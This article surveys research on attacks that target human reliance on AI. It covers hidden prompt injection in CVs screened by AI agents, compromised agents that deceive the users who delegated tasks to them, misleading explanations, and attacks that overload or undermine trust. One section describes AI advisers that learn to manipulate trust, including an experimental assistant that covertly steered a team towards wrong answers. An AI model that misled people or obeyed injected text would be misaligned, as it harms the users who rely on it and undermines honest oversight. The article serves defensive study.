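# Defending Human-AI Systems Against Attacks on Human Trust and Reliance

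## How people come to rely on AI, and how that reliance can be attacked

A human-AI system is a person and an AI that together make a decision or take an action, such as a doctor reading scans with a diagnostic model or a manager hiring with a language model. The AI will sometimes be wrong, but its errors do harm only if the person fails to catch them. An attack on reliance succeeds by changing what the person accepts, rejects or overlooks.

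A hiring manager asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as file readers or email, to find the best candidate in a pile of CVs. One applicant has inflated their qualifications in text that is hidden from human readers but readable by software. The agent ranks that applicant first, and the manager accepts the ranking. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built this scenario and eight others into a simulated workplace and gave each of 303 people three of them. They use the term agent-mediated deception for cases where a compromised agent misleads the user who delegated a task to it. When the only protection was a one-time disclaimer, 8.6% of participants reported anything odd, and 2.7% could describe what had gone wrong. These figures measure how many people noticed the attack, which is a close but imperfect guide to how many accepted the agent's output,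 because a manager who preferred another candidate anyway would have defeated the attack without noticing it.

Some job applicants hide text in their CVs to influence AI screening. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the injections gave the AI no instructions and simply added material such as lists of skills. The 1% figure measures attempts, not how many recruiters then interviewed someone they would otherwise have passed over.

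The older and much larger field of adversarial examples has a narrower focus. A classic adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. The attack counts as a success if the model's output changes. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) score CV attacks this way in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They had two models rank pools of ten synthetic CVs, with one sentence of praise added to one CV. When the candidates were equally experienced, the sentence raised that CV by about four places under DeepSeek-V3.2 and by less than one place under GPT-4o-mini. The researchers state that they did not model shortlisting, interviews or human review.

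*Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) argues that an attack that fools only the model is incomplete, because the person may still catch the wrong answer before it affects the final decision. An attacker who understands the person can make that less likely, and may be able to do so with a misleading explanation alone, without changing the model's answer.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the observable act of following the AI's advice or letting it act. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

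*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured trust, over-reliance and under-reliance over sequences of 30 problems. Each participant answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then switch. Afterwards the participant learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Among problems where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, over-reliance was the share of wrong AI answers that participants switched to, and under-reliance was the share of correct AI answers that they rejected. Medical doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Measuring reliance this way in hiring would require knowing whom the manager would have chosen alone, which few companies are likely to record.

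Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. An attack can make the AI less reliable on that task than its past performance suggests. Suppose the hiring agent ranks honest CVs well but can be manipulated by hidden text. A manager who has seen only honest CVs for months will have good reason to trust its rankings, but she will trust them too much when a manipulated CV arrives.

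Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, makes this worse. Li and colleagues connect it with delegation. Someone who has handed a job to an agent asks whether it is done, rather than whether it is safe, as they would with an unexpected email. Before the study's tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often check AI output. One of them said he trusted the AI with the logic and looked for simple syntax errors.

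The doctors' trust and reliance moved together, but the two don't always. A manager with 300 CVs to review in one afternoon may have little trust in the agent and follow its ranking anyway, while a colleague who trusts it may still read every CV because company policy requires it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought more highly of their teachers than of AI but turned to AI more, partly because they faced social barriers to approaching a teacher. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), making an assistant warmer or more personalised had no significant effect on whether people followed its advice. Of the kinds of trust in that study, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted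 reliance, and the link was modest.

A designer cannot infer how much people rely on an AI from how much they trust it, or the reverse. A trust questionnaire will miss the reliance of a manager who follows an AI's ranking out of haste. Conversation logs show what users type next but reveal little about their beliefs and later decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

The timing of a trust measurement also affects what can be concluded from it. Li and colleagues found that participants with high and low initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate, 8.3% and 8.2%. Trust in the agent's output on the particular task appeared far more informative, with 23.2% of people with low trust noticing an attack, compared with 7.0% of people with high trust. But participants gave that rating after the task, in the same questionnaire that asked whether anything had seemed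 unusual, so noticing the attack may have caused the low trust. In a different comparison from the same study, people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust than those who didn't, 3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale. The evidence on initial trust is therefore mixed, and too weak to predict who will be fooled.

### The reliance loop

People revise how much they rely on an AI as they use it. A person decides whether to check the AI's output, acts on it or overrides it, sees some outcome, and adjusts how closely to check next time. Fan and colleagues divide this loop into two judgements. The person first decides whether to rely on the AI for the task, given its record and the circumstances, and then whether the output looks good enough to act on.

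One example is a car whose vision system misreads a stop sign. A driver who distrusts the system looks at the sign and brakes. If the driver trusts the system, they may never look at the sign, but they can still notice the car speeding up when it should slow down, which is a later and weaker chance to catch the error.

Fan and colleagues conclude that an attacker who causes frequent, obvious errors loses influence, because people stop following the AI. They also conclude that people check the AI less after a run of correct answers, so one well-placed error can then go unnoticed. Both ideas are plausible, and studies of ordinary AI errors support the claim that visible mistakes reduce trust. The evidence on timing, however, comes from a simulation that uses update equations in place of people.

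The loop also depends on people learning the outcome. Srinivasan and Thomason told their participants the correct answer after every problem, but a hiring manager learns how a new employee performs only months later, and almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. If an attack causes no visible failure, people may even count it as a success. Li and colleagues saw signs of this, since participants who missed an attack often reported more trust in AI afterwards than before.

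### What shifts reliance

Observed accuracy has the clearest effect on trust of the factors that Fan and colleagues review. People trust an AI more as they see it get things right, and a few conspicuous errors often make them hesitate. Bad experiences seem to affect trust more than good ones do.

People who are confident in their own judgement generally defer less to AI, but this can depend on when confidence is measured. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, higher confidence in unaided decisions was associated with slightly less reliance on AI advice, while higher confidence during AI-assisted evaluations was associated with more. Confidence during assisted evaluations may come partly from the advice itself, so a defence that treated it as a sign of independent judgement would fail to protect people who rely more on the AI.

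Findings conflict on how risk affects reliance. Fan and colleagues cite work in which people become more willing to use AI as errors become more costly, and other work in which people facing surgery or air-traffic control prefer their own judgement. Both could be true if high stakes make people want help and also make them inspect it, but that is a guess. Evidence about people's awareness of risk is even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues' participants rated the manipulation of a medical report as the most severe of the nine manipulations, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a gap between awareness and action. However, their sample questionnaire asks about severity only after revealing the manipulation, so the rating is weak evidence of what people had in mind while they worked.

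The effect of task complexity on trust is also unsettled. According to Fan and colleagues' review, some studies found more trust on simple tasks, some found more on complex ones, and several found the least at moderate complexity. One suggested explanation is that researchers have used "complexity" to mean different things, such as the number of parts in a task, the coordination it needs and how fast it changes.

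Time pressure tends to increase reliance. In the pathology experiment, a score for how far people moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one, a statistically significant difference, though the comparison covered only 28 participants. Fan and colleagues also cite research in which longer decision windows increased both acceptance and accuracy. These findings may be compatible, because people with time can check advice and accept it when it is good, while people without time accept it unchecked. Unchecked acceptance is what an attacker can exploit, and a total acceptance rate would not distinguish it from acceptance after checking.

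Neither the pathology experiment nor Srinivasan and Thomason's included an attacker, so they show how people respond to an AI's ordinary mistakes. An attacker can choose a time when the user is busy, or the task on which the user feels least sure, and the effect could then be quite different in size.

### Adaptive defences and fixed disclaimers

If reliance varies this much with the person and the moment, a fixed safeguard will often be wrong for one of them. An adaptive defence changes with the person's state, the risk of the action or signs of attack. Designing one means choosing what it senses, what rule it applies and what it changes.

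Srinivasan and Thomason built a system that adapted its advice to the trust score the user had reported after the previous problem. If the score was low, it added an explanation supporting the AI's answer, and if the score was high, it added reasons the answer might be wrong. Across science questions and medical diagnoses, this cut inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance together) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The system's main weakness was that users had to rate their trust after every problem, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour alone were not accurate enough to replace the ratings.

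A designer could give the hiring agent the same structure. Zhang and colleagues have built a detector that compares the text a machine extracts from a CV with what a person would see on the page. A defence could detect a mismatch, apply the rule that any mismatch in a highly ranked CV needs attention, and withhold the ranking until the manager has read the hidden passage. This defence responds to a sign of attack and does not need to estimate anyone's trust.

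A fixed disclaimer has none of these parts. It detects nothing and shows everyone the same words, whatever the AI has just produced. In Li and colleagues' study, only 24% of users confirmed having noticed the disclaimer shown at the start. Better wording has limited benefits. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a set of cards describing specific risks of using language models for health information. Among the 500 participants, the cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation but did not raise overall confidence in deciding when to rely on AI. Compared with the generic disclaimer, they raised confidence among participants who knew more about AI and lowered it among those less inclined toward analytical thinking. The study did not measure whether anyone relied on AI more wisely, but these differences are a reason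 to try fitting the message to the reader.

An adaptive defence carries a risk that the disclaimer does not, because an attacker may be able to fake whatever the defence senses. A rule that relaxes checks for some users gives the attacker a reason to make every user look like one of them. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI made its errors at random, so their results don't show how such a rule would hold up against someone trying to trigger it.

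### How rarely adversarial research studies people

Fan and colleagues tried to measure how much research on adversarial machine learning deals with people. Among 9,275 papers dated 2021 to 2025 on a list kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, they found 9 that engaged meaningfully with human-related topics.

The researchers reached that number in three steps. First, they kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one keyword, such as "human", "trust", "behavior" or "confidence". They say they used 15 keywords but list only 14. This left 5,719 papers, more than half the total, which is unsurprising because authors often use "behavior" and "confidence" to describe models. The researchers then scored how close each abstract was in meaning to written descriptions of six human-related categories, using a similarity cut-off of 0.4. Finally, they checked the results by hand.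 Four of the nine papers fell under trust in AI systems, three under ethical and social implications, and two under human perception. None fell under effects on decision-making, usability or human-in-the-loop analysis.

Fan and colleagues' own references suggest the count is too low. They cite a 2023 paper by Lu, Li, Chiang and Yin on attacks that reduce trust and reliance in AI-assisted decision-making. It may be one of the four papers counted under trust, but it would fit at least as well under decision-making, where they count none. They also cite a 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues on image manipulations that influence human perception, but their table has no paper on human perception for that year. An abstract that describes its user study in only half a sentence could easily fall below the similarity cut-off.

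The larger gap is in the starting list. Carlini (2018) describes adversarial examples as the sub-field of evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters a model's input at the time of use. The list draws on the preprint server arXiv. It stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which continues it. Research on human-computer interaction and on usable security, the study of how people cope with warnings, phishing and other security demands, often appears at separate conferences and uses other terms. The keyword list does not include "reliance", "warning" or "phishing". Raees and Papangelis found their 22 experiments on appropriate reliance by searching Scopus and the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, and they excluded work that had appeared only as a preprint. The count of nine is good evidence that specialists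 in adversarial examples seldom study users, but much weaker evidence about how much anyone else knows.

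## Listing the attacks a system must withstand

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. Security researchers usually write one for the software. A human-AI system also needs one for the person using it, because a doctor or manager can accept a harmful answer from the AI even when nobody has altered it.

### A threat model for the person

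A designer can start by asking what the attacker wants the person to do, which channel the attacker controls, what they know about the person, whether the attacker can adapt, and what counts as success.

Take a clinical adviser, an AI that reads a patient's record and gives a doctor a diagnosis with a written explanation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, describe a tool of this kind in which one central configuration sets the style of every explanation. An attacker who tampered with that configuration could reach every doctor who uses the tool. The threat model might look like this:

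| Question | Answer for the clinical adviser |
|---|---|
| Goal | Doctors accept the adviser's diagnosis when it is wrong. |
| Channel | The wording of explanations. The attacker cannot change the patient's record, the diagnosis or the options on the screen. |
| Knowledge of the user | How doctors in general respond to different kinds of explanation, but nothing about this doctor. |
| Adaptation | None. The attacker sets the wording once and never sees which diagnoses doctors accept. |
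| Success | A doctor records a wrong diagnosis that she would have rejected with an honestly worded explanation. |

A change in one row can call for a different defence. If the attacker could also alter the patient's record, a doctor who checked the explanation against the record would find that the two agreed. If the attacker could see which diagnoses doctors accepted, they could try several wordings and keep the one that worked best.

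The rows also have to be consistent with each other. In *Position*, Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the person decides when to rely on the AI, which is a sensible worst case. They also assume that the attack cannot affect the person's own judgement. That is reasonable for an altered road sign that fools only the car's camera, but not for an explanation written to change a doctor's mind.

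The same paper contains a formula for success over a series of n tasks:

attack score = (1/n) × Σ L(yᵢ, yᵢ′)

Here yᵢ is the correct answer to task i, yᵢ′ is the decision that takes effect after any human correction, and L measures how far apart they are. If the attacker succeeds only when every decision goes wrong, the formula multiplies the losses instead of averaging them. For a clinical adviser, this score is more useful than the model's error rate because it leaves out errors that the doctor catches. Doctors and AI systems both make ordinary mistakes, so the score will be above zero even without an attack. A designer should correct for this by subtracting the score measured on comparable cases that nobody attacked.

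### Deception through a compromised agent

In agent-mediated deception, the attacker reaches the user by corrupting something the agent depends on, such as a file, a stored note or a tool, rather than approaching the user directly as in phishing. Li and colleagues give the example of a mail agent that reads a malicious email, sends private data to the attacker and deletes the evidence. Phishing training teaches people to inspect suspicious messages, but the agent's user may never see the email.

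Li and colleagues classify these attacks by which of three user assumptions they break, and call these assumptions trust boundaries. At the perception boundary, the user assumes that the agent is working from authentic information, which an attacker could break with a forged laboratory report. At the memory boundary, the user assumes that the agent keeps an accurate record of the context from one task to the next, which an attacker could break with a false allergy note left over from an earlier session. At the action boundary, the user assumes that the agent's tools do what they appear to do, which an attacker could break with an ordering tool that submits a different dose from the one on the screen.

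The doctor can check something different at each boundary: the original report, the source of the stored note, or a pharmacy record that the agent did not write. The categories can overlap, since an agent that reads a forged report today may also store it and use it next month. The evidence is also uneven across boundaries. Of the nine scenarios in Li and colleagues' workplace experiment, five broke the perception boundary, three the memory boundary and only one the action boundary, a split they chose because attacks on perception are the most common in the research literature. With a single action scenario, nobody can tell whether that scenario's results reflect the boundary or the particular task.

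Security practitioners have begun to list exploited trust as a separate risk. In December 2025, the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, an open-source security community, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. One category is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09). OWASP (2025) describes it as cases where confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions.

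ASI09 covers the point at which a person approves what the agent proposes. Other categories cover how the agent went wrong, such as ASI06 for poisoned memory, so one incident can fall under both. If a hospital removed the false allergy note and closed the case under ASI06, it would not have explained why the doctor approved the prescription. OWASP presents its categories as problems that early users of agents have already had. Its short descriptions include an example for poisoned memory and one for rogue agents, but none for ASI09. The category is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry about the problem, but only weak evidence of how often it happens.

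### Misleading explanations

An adversarial explanation is one an attacker frames to keep a person trusting a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan and colleagues tested such explanations on 205 people from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions in random order, each with the AI's answer and a short explanation. The AI's answer was wrong on 30 of them. The researchers had a language model write all the explanations, telling it which answer to argue for each time.

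The researchers varied the framing along four dimensions:

- Reasoning mode, such as an analogy, a step-by-step derivation or a statement of uncertainty.
- Evidence type, which could be citations and statistics, equations, or no outside evidence.
- Communication style, which could be neutral, flattering or empathetic.
- Presentation format, which was either plain prose or text with visual emphasis such as tables and bold type.

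Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave a reason. They could say that the explanation had or had not convinced them, that they were confident about the answer anyway, or that they did or did not trust AI models.

Fan and colleagues summarise the effect of an attack as a trust miscalibration gap. For question q and framing s, it is

ΔT(q, s) = mean trust in the adversarial explanation − mean trust in the benign explanation

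with both means taken over users. A gap of zero means that people trust the wrong answer as much as the correct one, and a positive gap means that they trust it more. A large negative gap means that they can tell the two apart.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Based on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
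| Based on trust in AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |

The first row is the most striking because participants based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation. Fan and colleagues describe trust in wrong and correct answers as nearly identical. They also call the gap positive, although their means give a slightly negative one. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not prove that the two levels of trust were equal. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 points in favour of wrong answers to 0.18 points in favour of correct ones, so any difference in this group was probably small.

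The researchers' grouping of the ratings may have contributed to that result. Participants gave a reason with each rating. Someone who recognised a wrong answer could give their own knowledge as the reason for a low rating, and that rating would then fall outside the explanation group. The ratings that remained in the group would come disproportionately from people who could not tell when an answer was wrong. Across all the ratings, participants trusted correct answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they had at least some ability to tell them apart.

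It is also unclear how much the framing added to people's trust in the wrong answers. The definition of the gap compares a framed explanation with an unframed one, but the researchers used the same templates for wrong and correct answers, and no group saw the wrong answers without an explanation. The study does show that many people struggled to tell wrong answers from correct ones when both were equally well argued, which is still a serious problem for a clinical adviser.

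Two features of the study's design limit what a hospital could conclude from it. First, participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the study measured trust but not reliance. A doctor might rate an explanation 5 out of 7 and still order another test. Second, three quarters of the answers were wrong, an error rate no hospital would tolerate for long. So many errors may have made participants warier than ordinary users. Participants also saw few runs of correct answers that could build their trust, and a real attacker would probably benefit from such runs.

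Some framings seemed to work better than others. Explanations with citations and statistics earned more trust than those without outside evidence in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or empathy. The most effective combination, with a gap of 0.91, used citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. That ranking deserves little weight because there were only 1,880 ratings of correct answers for 126 possible combinations, or about 15 each, so chance alone could put some far ahead. The finding about citations is based on much more data and is more worrying for medicine, where doctors expect good advice to have a calm tone and refer to a journal.

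Who counts as vulnerable depends on the measure. Fan and colleagues place people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, and participants who strongly trusted AI did rate wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61 on average. But they rated correct answers 5.78, the largest difference of any initial-trust group. Participants aged 18 to 24 barely distinguished the two, with a gap of −0.14. A defence that singled out people who strongly trust AI for extra warnings would target a group that was comparatively good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

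The study offers less evidence on how attacks build up over time. A wrong previous answer had almost no effect on trust in the current one. Trust was much lower after a run of "detected" attacks, but the researchers counted an attack as detected whenever someone rated it 3 or below. A habitually sceptical participant would give a long run of low ratings followed by another, without having learned anything from the attacks.

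Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured decisions directly. They first collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks, including judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether a defendant would reoffend. The AI's explanations were scores showing how much each feature had contributed to its recommendation. For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the scores. They then searched for scores that would push people towards a chosen decision while still appearing to support the AI's recommendation.

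The chosen decisions were discriminatory. In the income task, for example, the manipulated scores were meant to make people predict high incomes for men and low ones for women. All participants received the same AI recommendations, but those who saw manipulated scores made significantly less fair decisions than those who saw ordinary explanations in three of the four tasks, on one of two fairness measures. The difference in the fourth task was marginal.

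Participants rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin did not ask them whether they suspected tampering, so the ratings are only indirect evidence that participants missed it. For a threat model, it matters more that the attack required so little knowledge. Li and Yin manipulated the explanations without access to the AI model, using the average behaviour of at most 80 people per task. An attacker who can collect a few dozen people's responses to an AI clinical adviser may not need to know anything about the doctor being targeted.

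### Badly timed errors

An attacker who can make the AI err, but cannot control what it writes, can still choose when it errs. They need to know when the person is likely to accept an output without checking it, which in practice requires some knowledge of the person's workload, habits or recent experience with the AI.

In *Position*, Fan and colleagues describe how the setting changes the attacker's options. In low-risk work such as sorting email, people often accept suggestions without much scrutiny, so an attacker can cause larger and more frequent errors. In slow, high-stakes work such as non-urgent clinical reviews, people look more closely and may abandon the AI after catching a mistake, so the errors have to be subtle. In emergency triage, the stakes are high and there is no time to check the AI's advice. A hospital that uses the same AI adviser in its outpatient clinic and its emergency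 department should therefore write a separate threat model for each.

These arguments draw on research into ordinary reliance, and Fan and colleagues' own evidence on timing is simulated.

### Overloading the person's attention

Many systems pass a case to a person when the AI is unsure. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can exploit this with a "dual denial of decision" attack. The attacker alters inputs to make the AI less confident in its answer, without necessarily changing the answer. The AI then refers those cases to its human partner, whose attention is limited.

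The idea builds on sponge attacks, in which an input makes a model use far more computing time or energy than usual. Tag and colleagues cite a demonstration in which such an attack raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. A company can respond by adding computers much faster than it can add alert doctors. Tag and colleagues write that sustained attention, a heavy mental load, and stress can each wear a person down. They cite research in which performance declined significantly over demanding tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

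In their medical example, the adviser reports low confidence in a diagnosis and highlights the wrong parts of a scan. The clinician studies irrelevant areas, orders unnecessary tests and perhaps calls in a colleague whom other patients need. In another example, an attacker makes an automated system flag many emergency loan applications, and people in urgent need wait while staff review the flagged applications. The attacker may not care how any single case turns out, so the success row of the threat model has to include delay and mistakes on cases the attacker never touched.

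Tag and colleagues suggest monitoring the person as well as the machine. Wearable sensors could estimate mental load, and occasional questions with known answers could show whether the person is still performing well. If the person is overloaded, the system could suppress interruptions or give more AI support. More AI support is risky during an attack because it shifts work to the component the attacker is confusing. Postponing routine cases or bringing in a second doctor would be slower but safer.

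The proposal is conceptual, without experimental evidence, and Tag and colleagues list the extent of the vulnerability among the open questions. The mechanism is plausible partly because it can occur without an attacker, since frequent requests to approve an agent's actions can also wear down attention.

### Making people abandon a sound AI

An attacker can also benefit when people trust a system too little. Someone who wanted to discredit the clinical adviser could cause a few conspicuous errors so that doctors would ignore its correct diagnoses.

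Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, studied which errors do the most damage. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of a model that was 96% accurate on test images. Participants named the species, saw the model's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers attacked five of the first 16 photographs so that the model would misidentify the bird. For some participants they chose the five at random. For others they chose birds that people tend to feel sure about. They predicted this confidence from how much an earlier group of 179 people had agreed on the species. The next ten photographs were not attacked, and the model was right about all of them, so any final answer that differed from the model's was wrong.

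People who had seen the model fail on birds they felt sure about were less likely to end up with its answer later (p = 0.031). They also reported somewhat lower trust, though that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). It made no detectable difference whether the model's wrong answer was a random species or the one least similar to the bird in the photograph.

The effect was small. The choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation in how often people's final answers matched the model's. That measure also includes people who named the right bird on their own and so agreed with the model without relying on it. A more direct measure, how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing, showed no significant difference. Every participant experienced attacks, so the experiment cannot measure how much the attacks reduced reliance overall. It supports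 the modest conclusion that errors on cases people find easy probably reduce trust in an AI more than other errors do.

Lu and colleagues also wrote down what such an attacker is trying to maximise:

U = w_a × N_accept + w_r × N_reject − c × N_attack

The three counts are the number of times the person accepts the AI's advice, the number of times they reject it, and the number of attacks. The weights w_a and w_r are what each acceptance and each rejection is worth to the attacker, and c is the penalty for each attack, including the risk of exposure. In simulations, the researchers set w_a to 0 and w_r to 0.5. When c was low, attacking constantly worked about as well as any other strategy, and when c was very high, not attacking was best. In between, an attacker that adapted to whether the user accepted advice outperformed every fixed strategy they tried. They tested the adaptive attacker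 only on simulated users, so its advantage against real users is unknown.

The formula helps a defender because it separates the attacker's gain from the cost of the attack, c. Better detection raises c. Lu and colleagues suggest giving the AI extra protection on tasks where people feel confident, or using decoy tasks of that kind to expose attackers. A defence can also help the attacker. If the hospital responds to every suspected attack with a warning not to trust the adviser, an attacker who wants people to reject the adviser's advice only has to arouse suspicion.

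### An AI that learns to mislead

An adviser can give misleading advice without an outside attacker. Suppose the hospital trained its adviser partly on how often doctors accepted its diagnoses. Training would then reward explanations that won acceptance, whether or not the diagnosis was right, and the adviser could learn to persuade doctors when it should inform them. OWASP covers this broader kind of failure in a separate category, Rogue Agents (ASI10), which includes misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

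*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI can learn to exploit a team's trust. Three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions together, and the people did not know that the assistant was working against them. The assistant used a model of how their trust changed to steer the group towards worse decisions. The researchers tried two such models, one based on earlier literature and one learned from data, and the assistant harmed the team with both. The experiment shows that an AI can find ways to exploit trust when researchers give it that aim, but not whether ordinary training would produce the same aim.

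The same five questions still apply, but the answers are less reassuring. The goal is whatever the training happened to reward. The channel is everything the adviser writes, including its statements of confidence. The adviser may know a good deal about each doctor from past conversations, and it can adapt during a conversation or through further training. A detector that looks for hidden text or altered templates would find nothing, because nobody has tampered with anything. The doctor would need evidence that the adviser did not produce, such as the original scan, a laboratory result or a colleague's opinion formed before seeing the adviser's answer.

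## Predicting how trust changes under attack

A doctor's chance of catching a wrong diagnosis from an AI clinical adviser depends partly on how much she trusts it at that moment. A defender who could predict her trust could work out when she is most likely to miss a wrong answer and when an attacker would choose to strike. But her trust is hard to measure, because the software records only whether she accepts or rejects its advice, and few doctors would put up with rating their trust after every patient.

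A user model is a system's estimate of how a particular person trusts the AI, checks its advice and makes decisions. The simplest user models predict trust from the AI's successes and failures, so the system needs to ask the user few questions. Two such models both predict that visible errors lower trust and that good advice rebuilds it. They make different predictions about the effect of an error after a long run of good advice, which is when an attacker would most want to attack.

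### Trust as a running average

Fan and colleagues, in *Position*, treat trust as a running average that changes after every task:

r′ = αr + (1 − α)d

Here r is the person's trust before the task, d is a score for how well the AI seemed to do, and r′ is the person's trust afterwards. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier trust counts. If trust is at or above a threshold, the person relies on the AI. Below the threshold, they work out their own answer and compare it with the AI's, so their trust can recover even while they are not relying on the AI.

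Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor starts with trust of 0.8, relies on the adviser when her trust is at least 0.7, and has an α of 0.5. A clean case scores 1 and an attacked case scores 0.2. An attacker who can tamper with two of her cases could attack two in a row or space the attacks out.

| Case | Trust before the case (attacks on 1 and 3) | What happens | Trust before the case (attacks on 1 and 2) | What happens |
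|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Attack succeeds | 0.80 | Attack succeeds |
| 2 | 0.50 | Clean, she works alone | 0.50 | Attack fails, she works alone |
| 3 | 0.75 | Attack succeeds | 0.35 | Clean, she works alone |
| 4 | 0.48 | Clean, she works alone | 0.68 | Clean, she works alone |
| 5 | 0.74 | Clean, she relies on it | 0.84 | Clean, she relies on it |

Both spaced attacks succeed because the clean case between them raises her trust from 0.5 to 0.75. When the attacks are back to back, the second one fails because she is making her own diagnoses. It also lowers her trust to 0.35, so she needs two more clean cases before she relies on the adviser again.

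Suppose she loses trust as quickly as before but regains it more slowly, with an α of 0.8 after clean cases. The first attack still takes her trust to 0.5. Clean cases then raise it to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.74, so she needs three clean cases instead of one before she relies on the adviser again, and an attack on the third case would fail. But she also handles three cases without the adviser's help, and if she is less accurate than the adviser, some of those patients will be worse off.

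Slow recovery also helps an attacker who wants her to abandon the adviser. With these numbers, one visible error in every four cases would keep her working alone on the other three. Slow recovery protects her only if her trust falls quickly. If α were 0.8 for both falling and recovering trust, the first attack would lower her trust only to 0.68, and one clean case would bring it back above the threshold.

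In the full version of the model, Fan and colleagues combine the performance score with a second term for self-confidence, risk, complexity and time pressure. They chose the shape of each part from their reading of the literature and did not fit it to behavioural data. For example, the complexity part is the square of complexity, so it only rises, although they describe reliance as growing with complexity and then perhaps falling when a task becomes overwhelming. The model is useful for reasoning about the order of attacks, but it can't predict how many errors a particular doctor will tolerate.

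### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

With a fixed α, an error has the same weight whether it comes on the first day or after a year of good advice. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which experience makes trust harder to move. It keeps a tally of good evidence, S, and bad evidence, F:

predicted trust = S / (S + F)

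Each success adds w_s to S, and each failure adds w_f to F. The starting values of S and F represent the person's attitude before the first task. S and F are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, so the model gives a single prediction and a range around it. The range narrows as evidence builds up.

A doctor starts with S = 4 and F = 1, so her initial trust is again 0.8. With w_s = 1 and w_f = 2, her trust falls to 4/7, or 0.57, if the adviser fails on the first case. If the adviser fails after 20 successes, her trust falls only from 0.96 to 0.89.

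The two models are more closely related than they look. The tally model is a running average in which each success scores 1, each failure scores 0, and α grows with experience. For an outcome of weight w,

α = (S + F) / (S + F + w)

In the example, α is 0.71 for a failure on the first case and 0.93 for a failure after 20 successes. The person's past counts for more over time, so any single outcome has less effect.

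Guo and Yang did not use a threshold, but adding the same threshold of 0.7 to their model lets us compare the two models. After 20 clean cases, the running average with an α of 0.5 predicts that the doctor will accept one wrong diagnosis and then start working alone, while the tally predicts that she will accept five in a row. If the running average is correct, a defender could expect her to limit the damage herself after one visible error, but if the tally is correct, her long good experience with the adviser would be the main danger.

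The available evidence gives some support to the tally model. Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. They had help from an automated detector that was set to be 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and they reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Most people's trust varied at the start and then settled, as the model predicts. For most participants, failures weighed more than successes (w_f was larger than w_s).

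The researchers predicted each person's trust by starting with the weights that fitted the other 38 people. They adjusted these using the person's first ten ratings, then again after each new rating, which the person gave every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Asking for a rating every two trials reduced the error to 0.059, and asking every 25 trials raised it to 0.085.

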